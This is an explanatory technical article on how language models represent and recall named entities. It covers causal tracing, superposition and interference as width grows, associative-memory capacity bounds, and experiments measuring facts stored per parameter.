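# How Model Scale Affects the Internal Representation of Named Entities in Language Models

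## Named entities inside a language model, and what "distinct" and "scale" mean

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Ordinary text is full of named entities, which are particular people, places, organisations, works and events with proper names, such as Marie Curie, Georgia or the Eiffel Tower. To continue a sentence about one of them correctly, a model has to turn the name into an internal pattern of numbers from which later steps can recover facts, such as where Curie was born. Whether the patterns for different entities are further apart or closer together in a larger model depends on how the network processes a name, what counts as "apart", and what has been scaled up.

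### One sentence through a transformer

Take the prompt "Barack Obama was born in", which a trained model can complete with "Hawaii". Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Short common names may take one token, but "Mandelbrot" breaks into Mand, el, bro and t. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, counted the pieces in a standard test set and found that 87% of mentions took two tokens or more. (A mention is one occurrence in text of words that refer to an entity.)

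The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, whose number is the model's depth. At every position $i$, layer $l$ adds two contributions to the vector already there:

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which moves information only from earlier positions to later ones. The term $m$ comes from a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Because layers only add, each position has one running vector that accumulates content from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "in" into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

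Because attention flows one way, researchers usually take the vector at the last token of a mention as the entity representation. In "Barack Obama", the vector at "Barack" cannot draw on "Obama", so "Obama" is the first position where both parts of the name are available.

MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed to treat each block as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, its output is

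$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where the keys $k_i$ are the rows of the block's first weight matrix, the values $v_i$ are the rows of its second, and $f$ is a simple non-linear function. An input that points the same way as a key produces a large coefficient, and the block adds that much of the matching value to the running vector. One key with its value makes up a neuron. The team sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most, and had graduate students look for common threads. Every key had at least one. One key responded to text about TV shows, another to military passages ending in "base" or "bases". But a typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction matched none of the top predictions of its single memories. Even in its original form, then, the key-value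 picture did not imply one neuron per fact.

### The standard account of factual recall

Factual recall means producing a fact about an entity from the model's weights alone. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, located it with a method they named causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal, the second added random noise to the vectors of the name, and the third added the same noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the normal run. If restoring that vector brings back the answer "Seattle", the vector carries information needed for the answer.

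Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only an MLP contribution at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only an attention contribution recovered at most 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers store facts about entities. They modelled the second matrix of a block as a linear associative memory, a single matrix $W$ with $Wk \approx v$ for every stored key-value pair $(k, v)$. All entities share that matrix, so items with overlapping keys can disturb each other when read, which is called interference.

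*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how a model retrieves a fact about a named entity. In the Obama prompt, early attention brings information from "Barack" to the position of "Obama", where early MLP blocks add many of the person's attributes at once, regardless of which relation follows. Information about the relation ("was born in") next reaches the final token. In the upper layers, attention at the final token extracts the matching attribute from the vector at "Obama".

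The evidence for the enrichment step came from projecting the vector at the last name token onto the output vocabulary. In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 top-ranked tokens also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. For the extraction step, at least one attention update at the final token ranked the eventual answer first in 68.2% of queries, although that answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the entity's own vector. The study used only queries that the models answered correctly, so it doesn't show how models process names that were rare in their training data.

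Much of the outline has held up in newer models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the tracing on Google's Gemma-2-2B and finds the widest gap between MLP and attention effects in layers 3 to 10. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds an early lookup at the subject tokens even in a diffusion model, which fills in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. Restoring the MLPs of layers 1 to 8 in that model gives a score of 0.781, and adding the attention of layer 0 raises it to 0.943. This increase is expected if attention must assemble the name before the lookup can work.

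The evidence on timing is less clear. In Llama-3.1-8B, *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) finds that MLP output at the last name token favours the entity's own attributes over those of other entities, but the difference peaks at layer 30 of 32, which is hard to reconcile with "early" enrichment. However, the measure projects onto the output vocabulary, and Geva and colleagues warned that such projections approximate early layers poorly.

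*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models and found the early-MLP pattern in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more than the MLPs. One of the team's tests, which severs attention layers, did not show this larger contribution from attention. The team attributed this to the test suppressing attention too weakly, and a stricter knockout supported that explanation.

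Models also extract facts in more than one way. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies attention heads (the parallel sub-units of an attention layer) that depend only on the relation and promote answers of the right kind whichever entity the prompt names. Its preliminary results suggest that such heads depend more on the entity in larger models.

Experiments have weakened the idea of a fixed storage place the most. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether causal tracing predicts where an edit to the weights will succeed, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. A successful edit at some layer is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

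Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the entity's vector at one layer, fed it unchanged to all later layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still produced the answer. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, which is consistent with early enrichment. The vector was built in several steps, some of which skipped layers, and for more than 80% of facts the search found a second, usually deeper, route. Whether models use these backup routes in normal operation is unknown. The finished vector on its own failed to restore the answer in 44.5% of the Llama cases, because later tokens also drew on the entity's earlier states. A study that takes one vector from one layer may therefore miss part of what the model uses.

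The vector at a name's last token does not always encode the whole name. The best models that Morand and colleagues tested could regenerate about 65% of mentions exactly from that vector alone, and 93% when they could also copy from the surrounding text. However, a vector may still identify a person without containing every fragment of the surname.

### One name for several entities, several names for one

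Names do not match entities one to one. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into mention ambiguity and mention variability. A mention is ambiguous when it could refer to more than one entity, as "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state, and "Obama" could mean Barack or Michelle. Variability means that one entity can have several names, as with the team called both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby".

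Sakata and colleagues measure a name's ambiguity by the entropy $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the name's occurrences that refer to entity $i$. With natural logarithms, a name split evenly between two entities scores 0.69, and one split nine to one scores 0.33. To measure variability, they count the single-character changes needed to turn one form of a name into another, divide by the length of the longer form, and average over all pairs of forms. "NYC" and "New York City" are ten insertions apart, which gives 10/13, or 0.77.

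The two difficulties require opposite changes to the vectors. Both Georgias start with the same token vector at the embedding stage, and only context can separate them, which it does within the first several layers of Llama-2 7B. "NYC" and "New York City" start with different vectors that have to converge. Context after a name cannot affect the name's own vector, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. To get round this, Sakata and colleagues fed each sentence in twice and took the vector from the second copy.

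### Four meanings of "distinct"

Researchers who call entity representations distinct may mean that they form separate clusters, with the activations for mentions of one entity close together and away from those for other entities. Clustering does not require a trained probe, but it gives weight to every direction in the activation space, including those that reflect the topic of the sentence.

A more permissive criterion is that a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on activations, can read the relevant property. The probe can learn to ignore directions that don't help it predict that property. A probe can even read two entities from a single vector. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) recovered both the entity being described and the previous one from one token's activation, each in its own "slot".

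"Distinct" can also mean that the directions of different entities are nearly orthogonal (at right angles), so that reading along one picks up little of another. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ exactly orthogonal directions. In superposition, a model stores more than $d$ features by using directions that overlap somewhat.

Lastly, there may be specialisation, where particular neurons or weights serve only a few entities. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found a neuron in layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B that responds to Barack Obama, including most misspellings and variants of his name. Reversing and amplifying its activation cut a normalised score for recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, but left the score for Donald Trump at 0.996. The causal evidence was weaker in the other model families they tried.

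These criteria can disagree sharply about the same vectors. Suppose each vector holds the activations of just two neurons, so that it can be plotted as a point on a plane. All mentions of Marie Curie fall close to (10, 1), and all mentions of Pierre Curie close to (10, −1). The two groups don't touch, and a straight line separates them, so both clustering and a probe count the Curies as distinct. But their directions from the origin differ by only 11 degrees, and the first neuron responds equally to both.

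Varied contexts might stretch each cloud sideways into a long strip. The same line would still separate the two strips, but an algorithm that groups points by distance may cut across both and mix the husband's points with the wife's. If the husband and wife are instead single points at (1, 0) and (0, 1), they are orthogonal and each activates one neuron. Rotating both points by 45 degrees leaves them orthogonal and just as far apart, but each neuron now responds to both people. A larger model could therefore gain on one measure of distinctness and lose on another without any contradiction.

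Sparse autoencoders further complicate the choice of measure. To undo superposition, these networks learn to split activations into many rarely active features, each ideally with one meaning. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki et al., 2025) found that these features scored about as well as MLP neurons. On a test of reading concepts from a few features in Gemma-2-2B, the autoencoder scored 0.846, the model's own neurons 0.827, and a transformer with random weights 0.798. A high score on such a test therefore means little without an untrained network's score for comparison. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) also reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

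Some overlap between entities' vectors is useful. Physicists share properties, and a network that stores "is a scientist" in one direction can use it for all of them. Suppose each physicist's vector is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, and all the parts are equally long and at right angles to each other. Any two physicists' vectors then have a cosine similarity of 0.5 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), even though their individual parts don't overlap. Subtracting the average of the physicists' vectors from each one removes nearly all of this overlap.

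The shared part becomes a problem when it includes information that belongs to a similar entity. The top tokens that Geva and colleagues list for GPT-2's vector of Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta".

### What grows when a model is larger

Model names usually give the number of parameters, which depends on both width and depth. In a classic transformer of width $d$, each layer has about $4d^2$ parameters in attention and $8d^2$ in the MLP block, so $L$ layers have roughly $12Ld^2$, not counting the token vectors. This number doubles when the depth doubles and quadruples when the width does. Increasing the width gives every entity representation more dimensions and each layer more neurons, typically $4d$. Increasing the depth adds neurons and processing steps but leaves the number of dimensions unchanged.

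Pythia, a family of open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters by Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, shows why the distinction matters:

| Pythia model | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 |
| 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 |

The 1.0B model is wider and shallower than the 410M model. The 1.4B model has the same depth as the 410M model but twice the width, and it is deeper than the 1.0B model at the same width.

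Models from different families or years differ not only in size but also in the number of training tokens, the mix of data, the tokeniser, and the training methods current at release. Morand and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Phi models, for example, which differ in several of these ways. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, transferred knowledge from Phi-1.5 to Phi-2. Phi-3 has a smaller vocabulary, a different architecture and additional training to follow instructions. If Phi-3 separates entities better than Phi-1.5, size is only one possible cause. Family matters even at similar sizes, since Choe and colleagues found different recall patterns in Llama and Qwen models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

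Pythia removes most of these confounders because all its models were trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, in the same order and with the same tokeniser. Each entity therefore appeared equally often, and in the same sentences, in every model's training data. However, the largest Pythia model has only 12 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. The 70M model was also trained on about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the 12B model on about 25, so a difference between them may reflect how far each had progressed in training as well as their capacity. Researchers can test for this using the 154 checkpoints saved for each model.

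## What theory predicts about width and interference

In theory, a wider model should have less interference between the things it represents. This prediction comes from the geometry of random directions, and a similar prediction applies to facts stored in weights.

### Overlap between random directions

Two vectors of length 1 that point in random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions have a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 at a width of 768 and 0.011 at a width of 8,192. Overlap here means the dot product, which equals the cosine similarity for vectors of length 1. Rotating the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis does not change the dot product, which then equals the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/d$ and each coordinate has a typical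 size of $1/\sqrt{d}$.

Suppose next that an activation vector $x$ is the sum of item $i$ and 100 other items, all equally strong. Reading along the direction of item $i$ gives

$$x \cdot v_i = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j \cdot v_i$$

The 1 is the signal and the 100 overlaps are noise. The overlaps have random signs, so they partly cancel, and the noise has a typical size of $\sqrt{100/d}$, or 0.36 at width 768 and 0.11 at width 8,192. If a later step counts an item as present whenever its reading exceeds 0.5, it will wrongly count an absent item about 8% of the time at width 768 and about three times in a million at width 8,192. Halving the noise requires four times the width. The gain disappears if the wider vector carries proportionally more active items, since about 1,070 at width 8,192 are as noisy as 100 at width 768.

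Training can't improve much on random directions when there are far more items than dimensions. By the Welch bound, the largest overlap between vectors is then at least about $1/\sqrt{d}$, however the model arranges them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review how wide a layer must be to guarantee that every combination of $k$ active items can be read back. A fixed linear readout needs a width that grows roughly as $k^2$, while a decoder that searches for the few active items needs one that grows roughly as $k$. In both cases, the required width grows only logarithmically with the total number of candidate items.

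### Facts in a shared matrix

A sentence names only a few entities, but the weights have to hold facts about all of them at once. The standard model of such storage is the linear associative memory, which Meng and colleagues applied to MLP blocks. Its simplest form takes each key $v_k$ (say, an entity) and its value $u_k$ (the answer), forms their outer product, which is a $d \times d$ table of all products of their coordinates, and adds up the tables:

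$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n} u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad W v_i = u_i + \sum_{k \neq i} (v_k \cdot v_i)\, u_k$$

Multiplying $W$ by a key of length 1 returns the right value, plus a small amount of every other value in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the one used. The model then scores the result against each candidate value and picks the highest. Each other stored pair adds noise to a score equal to the product of two overlaps, one between keys and one between values. At width $d$ that product is about $1/d$, so the total noise from $n$ stored pairs is about $\sqrt{n}/d$. With 100,000 pairs, the noise is 0.41 at width 768 and 0.039 at width 8,192. It falls faster with width than the noise in an activation vector does because the matrix has $d^2$ entries.

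Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that with random keys and values this simple sum can recover all $n$ associations once $d^2$ exceeds $n$ by a factor that is only a power of $\log n$. If each key had its own dimension, the memory could hold only $d$ associations, so the larger capacity depends on overlap. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every question in a table of subjects and relations if either its attention or its MLP parameters grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts. A simplified version of that transformer learned in stages, including a "hallucination" stage in which it answered from the relation alone and gave the right kind of answer regardless of the subject.

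Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that, for large random problems, a matrix that retrieves every association exists if $d^2$ is above $2n \log n$ but not if it is below. The simple sum needs a $d^2$ of $8n \log n$. The logarithm appears because the right answer must score higher than all $n-1$ noisy alternatives, and the largest of $n$ Gaussian scores is about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ times their typical size. Setting $\sqrt{n}/d \times \sqrt{2 \log n}$ equal to the signal of 1 gives the threshold $d^2 = 2n \log n$.

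| | Width 768 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical overlap of two random directions | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| Noise from 100 other active items | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Associations a summed matrix can hold | about 8,200 | about 630,000 |
| Associations the best matrix can hold | about 29,000 | about 2.3 million |

The capacities come from formulas for the limit of very large $d$, so they are rough at these widths. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) reports that trained matrices of moderate size held somewhat more than the formula predicts. It also explains why the best matrix outperforms the simple sum. In the sum, the scores of correct answers vary widely, and some fall below a competitor's. The best matrix leaves the competitors' scores as spread out as before, but raises each correct score just above the expected highest competing score. Because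 the correct answer can score highest despite this interference, perfect recall is poor evidence that a model represents its entities separately.

Such a memory can retain information even when it is overloaded. Barnfield and colleagues show that when $n$ grows in proportion to $d^2$, no matrix can rank every right answer first, but a trained one can keep right answers near the top. Later layers could then choose among the leading candidates.

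### From overlap to loss

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used the same geometry to explain scaling laws, the regular fall in a model's loss (its average prediction error) as the model grows. They adapted a toy network from the AI company Anthropic that squeezes $n$ feature activations $x$ into $d$ numbers $h$ and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = W^{\top} x, \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(Wh + b)$$

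ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Row $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and some features are active more often than others. The team adjusted weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights, to control how many features the network represented.

In weak superposition, the network represents the most frequent features cleanly and ignores the rest, so the loss depends on how often the ignored features occur. If the frequency of the $i$-th feature is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$, the loss in the ideal case falls with width $d$ as $1/d^{\alpha-1}$. With $\alpha = 1.2$, increasing the width tenfold removes only 37% of the loss. In strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and their directions overlap. The loss scales with the squared overlaps, which average about $1/d$, so increasing the width tenfold removes 90% of it.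 This $1/d$ scaling held for several quite different frequency distributions, although the loss fell more steeply for very skewed ones.

Interference was greater among rarer features. The most frequent features, up to about $d^2/2$ of them, had long vectors with overlaps near the theoretical minimum, while rarer features had shorter vectors that overlapped more. If entities behave like these features, interference will be worst for the many entities that each appear rarely in training data.

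A narrow network may not represent its rarest features at all. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) found that the same kind of toy model has a critical width proportional to $E \log(n/E)$, where $E$ is the average number of features active at once. For 10,000 features with 50 active, that is a few hundred dimensions. A network narrower than this drops some features entirely, starting with the least frequent. Once the network is wider than this, every feature gets a direction and the loss begins to fall as $1/d$. A larger model could therefore represent an obscure entity that a smaller one omits, but with a lot of overlap, which would increase the number of entangled entities while improving recall.

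Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four open model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix, which converts the final vector into token probabilities. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as $1/d$. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/d^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$, close to the predicted exponent of 1.

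The features in this test are tokens, not entities. Most names take several tokens, and a model assembles its representation of the entity in earlier layers, not in the output matrix. The result makes it plausible that entity representations also overlap less in wider models, but the test did not measure that overlap.

### The dispute over scaling laws

Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argued that superposition cannot be a complete theory of features if models of equal performance also learn the same features. Two models can have the same number of parameters when the second is twice as wide and a quarter as deep. Earlier scaling studies found that such changes of shape barely affect the loss, so under Katta's assumption both models learn the same $F$ features. The second model has half as many neurons in total (Katta counts one per dimension per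 layer), so it must represent twice as many features per neuron. But under superposition, the number of features that can share a neuron depends on how rarely the features are active. That is a property of the text, so it is the same for both models and cannot explain the second model's denser packing.

One weakness of the argument is that it divides the features among the layers, although a transformer's residual stream can carry one feature through many of them. Another is that it assumes models pack features as tightly as the limit allows, when a model could be below the limit and still have room to pack them more tightly.

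Equal loss may also conceal different errors. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, give width and depth separate terms:

$$L = \frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}} + \frac{c_d}{d} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell} + L_0$$

Here $\tau$ is training time adjusted for the learning rate, $\ell$ is the number of layers, and $L_0$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The formula fits the Pythia models and DeepMind's Chinchilla models, though Liu and Gore consider the range of Pythia sizes too narrow to determine the width and depth terms. In the Chinchilla fit, the ratio of width to depth can vary from about 20 to 180 while the reducible loss rises by less than 5%. According to the formula, a wide, shallow model has less loss from overlap and more from its lack of layers, so Katta's two models could reach the same loss with different features.

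Shi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an exponent near 1 is consistent with the superposition account but doesn't show that superposition causes the fall in loss. Other mechanisms can produce the same exponent. Liu and colleagues cite a model in which many noisy units do the same job, and averaging them makes the error fall as $1/d$, although they think it applies mainly to networks with spare capacity. Depth also rises with width in the model families they tested, so the fitted 0.91 may include gains from extra layers.

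Superposition alone does not determine every exponent. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), by Chen, Chen and colleagues, a toy network with superposition has a loss that falls roughly as $1/t$ with training time $t$, whereas Liu and Gore derive $1/\tau^{1/3}$ from the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities. Shi and colleagues propose a stronger test, which would change the width or the feature statistics and check whether interference predicts the change in loss.

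### More entities, and related ones

Even if the theory is right about random directions, it doesn't settle whether larger models keep entities more distinct, because larger models also store more of them. Going from width 768 to 8,192 multiplies the entries of a square matrix by 114. If the model also stores 114 times as many associations, $\sqrt{n}/d$ doesn't change. Any two entities overlap less, but each has far more neighbours, so the total noise is the same. Training experiments that measure bits stored per parameter can test whether storage really grows in proportion to parameters. Activations have a similar trade-off. Guo and colleagues find that above the critical width, the loss grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, so a network twice as wide loses its advantage once about 1.4 times as many features are active.

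The other difficulty is that related entities are not random vectors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, separate the two sources of interference. Their memory expands each key into $R$ features and stores $N$ key-value pairs as summed outer products. If the values are unrelated, the cosine similarity between the vector it returns and the correct value is about

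$$C_i \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + F + S_i}}, \qquad F = \frac{N-1}{R}$$

where $S_i$ is the sum of the squared similarities between key $i$ and every other key. Adding features shrinks $F$ but leaves $S_i$ unchanged. Suppose that a physicist has 20 colleagues in the memory, each with a key similarity of 0.5, as in the earlier example of a shared "is a scientist" direction. $S_i$ is then at least 5, and $C_i$ cannot exceed 0.41 however large $R$ becomes. The team checked the formula on synthetic data and on representations of images, not on language models.

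The effect of overlap depends on what the model is trying to recall. In this example, the memory returns the physicist's own value at strength 1 and each colleague's at strength 0.5. If the values are birthplaces, all different, the right one still scores highest, but by half the margin it would have without overlap. If the values are professions, and everyone is a physicist, the contributions add up and strengthen the right answer. Overlap can therefore help a model name someone's profession while making it more likely to get their birthplace wrong.

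How much correlation reduces capacity also depends on the type of memory. Giorlandino and colleagues note that correlations among the coordinates of Gaussian vectors leave the capacity unchanged, because a trained matrix can undo them. In *Effects of Feature Correlations on Associative Memory Capacity*, Bielmeier and Friedland (2025) measured a slight loss of capacity in dense associative memory, a relative of attention, when features were correlated but the stored patterns were equally far apart.

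Training can even favour overlap between related items. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes features that share dimensions for lack of room from features that share them because the concepts are related. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the benefit with a similar toy network, trained to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occurred in passages of Wikipedia. Words that often occur together received aligned directions, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". With 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters by meaning. With 800, the clusters were weaker, as the random-direction theory would suggest, but they reappeared when the team added weight decay, so changing one training setting can offset a fourfold increase in width.

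## Training experiments: how many facts about entities fit in a model

If a larger model stores proportionally more facts, its extra width should, in theory, not reduce interference. Ordinary training text is poorly suited to testing whether it does, because nobody knows how often the text mentions each person or how many of the facts a model could guess. Several teams have therefore built their own training data, either by inventing people with random attributes or by taking triples from a database (a subject, a relation and an object, such as Paris, capital of, France). They train models of several sizes from scratch on this data and count the facts each one can reproduce. The researchers know every exposure (occurrence of a fact in training) and can vary the number of parameters while holding the data constant.

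### Bits per parameter in invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated profiles of up to 20 million fictional people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun, and a workplace determined by the employer. They used sentence templates to turn these attributes into short English biographies, with new wording almost every time a person appeared.

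The study measures knowledge in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. There were 263 possible employers, so knowing someone's employer is worth $\log_2 263 = 8.0$ bits. A birth date, with 67,200 possibilities, is worth 16.0. All the attributes of one person come to 47.6 bits. Partial knowledge earns partial credit: a model that has narrowed an employer down to two equally likely companies gets 7 of the 8 bits. For $N$ people and $P$ parameters, the formula is

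$$\text{bits per parameter} = \frac{N \log_2 (N_0 / e^{p_1}) + N \log_2 (S_0 / e^{p_2})}{P}$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million) and $S_0$ is the number of possible attribute combinations (about $2^{47.6}$). The terms $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's average losses on a person's name and attributes. If the model recalls the attributes perfectly, $p_2$ is zero, which gives the full 47.6 bits per person.

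After 1,000 exposures to each person, the amount that GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored peaked at slightly over 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. After some further training on questions about half of the people, the models could also use what they had stored to answer the same questions about the other half.

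Storing the attributes of a million people takes 47.6 million bits. A model that stores 2 bits per parameter needs about 24 million parameters for this, and one that stores 1 bit per parameter needs about 48 million. Storing their names as well would add 7.3 bits per person, raising these figures to about 27 million and 55 million.

At 2 bits per parameter, each person's attributes take up the equivalent of only 24 parameters. A single MLP neuron in a model of width 768 has 1,536 parameters, enough for the attributes of about 65 people. A model near its capacity therefore cannot have a separate neuron for every person. It could still have one for a famous person such as Obama, for whom Yona and colleagues found a neuron.

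Two bits is also more than a linear associative memory can store, since its threshold of $d^2 = 2n \log n$ corresponds to 0.72 bits per matrix entry.

### Parameters, computation and junk

Architecture made little difference to capacity after 1,000 exposures. Llama and Mistral designs stored about 2 bits per parameter, and so did GPT-2 models from which Allen-Zhu and Li had removed every MLP block. Attention weights can evidently store facts too, so results that locate recall in MLP blocks show where trained models tend to store facts, but not that facts must be stored there. At 100 exposures, removing the MLPs cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. GPT-2 also stored 1.3 times as much as the Llama and Mistral designs, a gap the researchers traced to the harder-to-train type of MLP in those designs.

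The experiments also tested quantisation, which rounds trained parameters to fewer bits. Rounding 16-bit parameters to 8 bits barely reduced capacity, while rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

A model's capacity depends much more on its total number of parameters than on how many it uses for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several alternative MLP blocks and sends each token through only some of them. A model with 32 such blocks per layer used 8.8% of its parameters per token, but after 1,000 exposures to each fact, its capacity per total parameter was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's.

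*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding computation without adding parameters. Its looped models run each token through the same stack of layers several times. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter, but the looped models were much better at combining facts. On most benchmarks, looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model stores more facts about entities.

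Irrelevant training data can reduce how much a model stores by more than any of these design choices. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people. Each junk person appeared less than once on average, so the models learned almost nothing about them. After 100 exposures to each person in the useful biographies, the models stored 20 times less about those people than models trained without junk. After 1,000 exposures, they stored 1.3 times less. When the junk instead repeated the same 1,000 people, it did no harm.

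Adding a special token to the start of each useful biography reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold. The models had learned which texts to store. How well a model learns about a moderately rare entity therefore depends on the surrounding data and the labelling of sources as well as the number of exposures.

### Why other experiments give other figures

*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used real facts from a table of 10 million companies. It defined capacity as the largest number of facts that a model could learn with at least 95% exact recall. Capacity rose linearly with model size, and a line fitted to small models correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times as large. Longer training raised capacity until about 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). With fewer than about 35 epochs, the models could hardly reach 95%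 recall.

The team repeated the test with facts from Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion triples. By extending the straight line, they estimated that a model would need 1,000 billion parameters, not counting token vectors, to learn all of Wikidata in 100 epochs, or about 67 parameters per triple. The estimate is rough at best, because they extrapolated more than 3,000-fold from the largest model they trained and 100 epochs is well short of saturation.

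In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on random strings, which contained no facts or language. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 704 bits. The team then calculated how many fewer bits it takes to describe the strings with the model than without it. As the dataset grew, this saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 strings.

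The estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably differ mostly because they measure different things. The higher estimate includes every memorised token of a random string, whereas the lower one includes only the names and attributes in biographies, even though the weights must also encode how English sentences express them. Numerical precision explains little of the gap, since doubling it from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised the random-string average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

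*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapts the method of Morris and colleagues to the memorisation of random labels and finds a much lower figure, 0.78 bits per parameter. One possible reason is that the model also has to tell the labelled examples apart, which the measurement doesn't count. Storage again grew roughly in proportion to model size, so this proportionality is better established than any particular number of bits per parameter. Uncertainty about that number matters for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they recall and cites a range of 2 to 4 bits.

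The straight line itself seems to break down in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* by Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026). They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise $N$ random triples without a single error. They tuned the training settings extensively and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. The smallest width grew only with the logarithm of $N$:

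$$d_{\min} \approx 2.76 \ln(N + 80.6) - 10.1$$

A statistical test rejected the alternatives the team tried, including a power law. The number of parameters in the transformer layer then grows as $(\log N)^2$, far more slowly than the number of facts. The team concludes that language models may be able to store substantially more knowledge than earlier experiments indicated.

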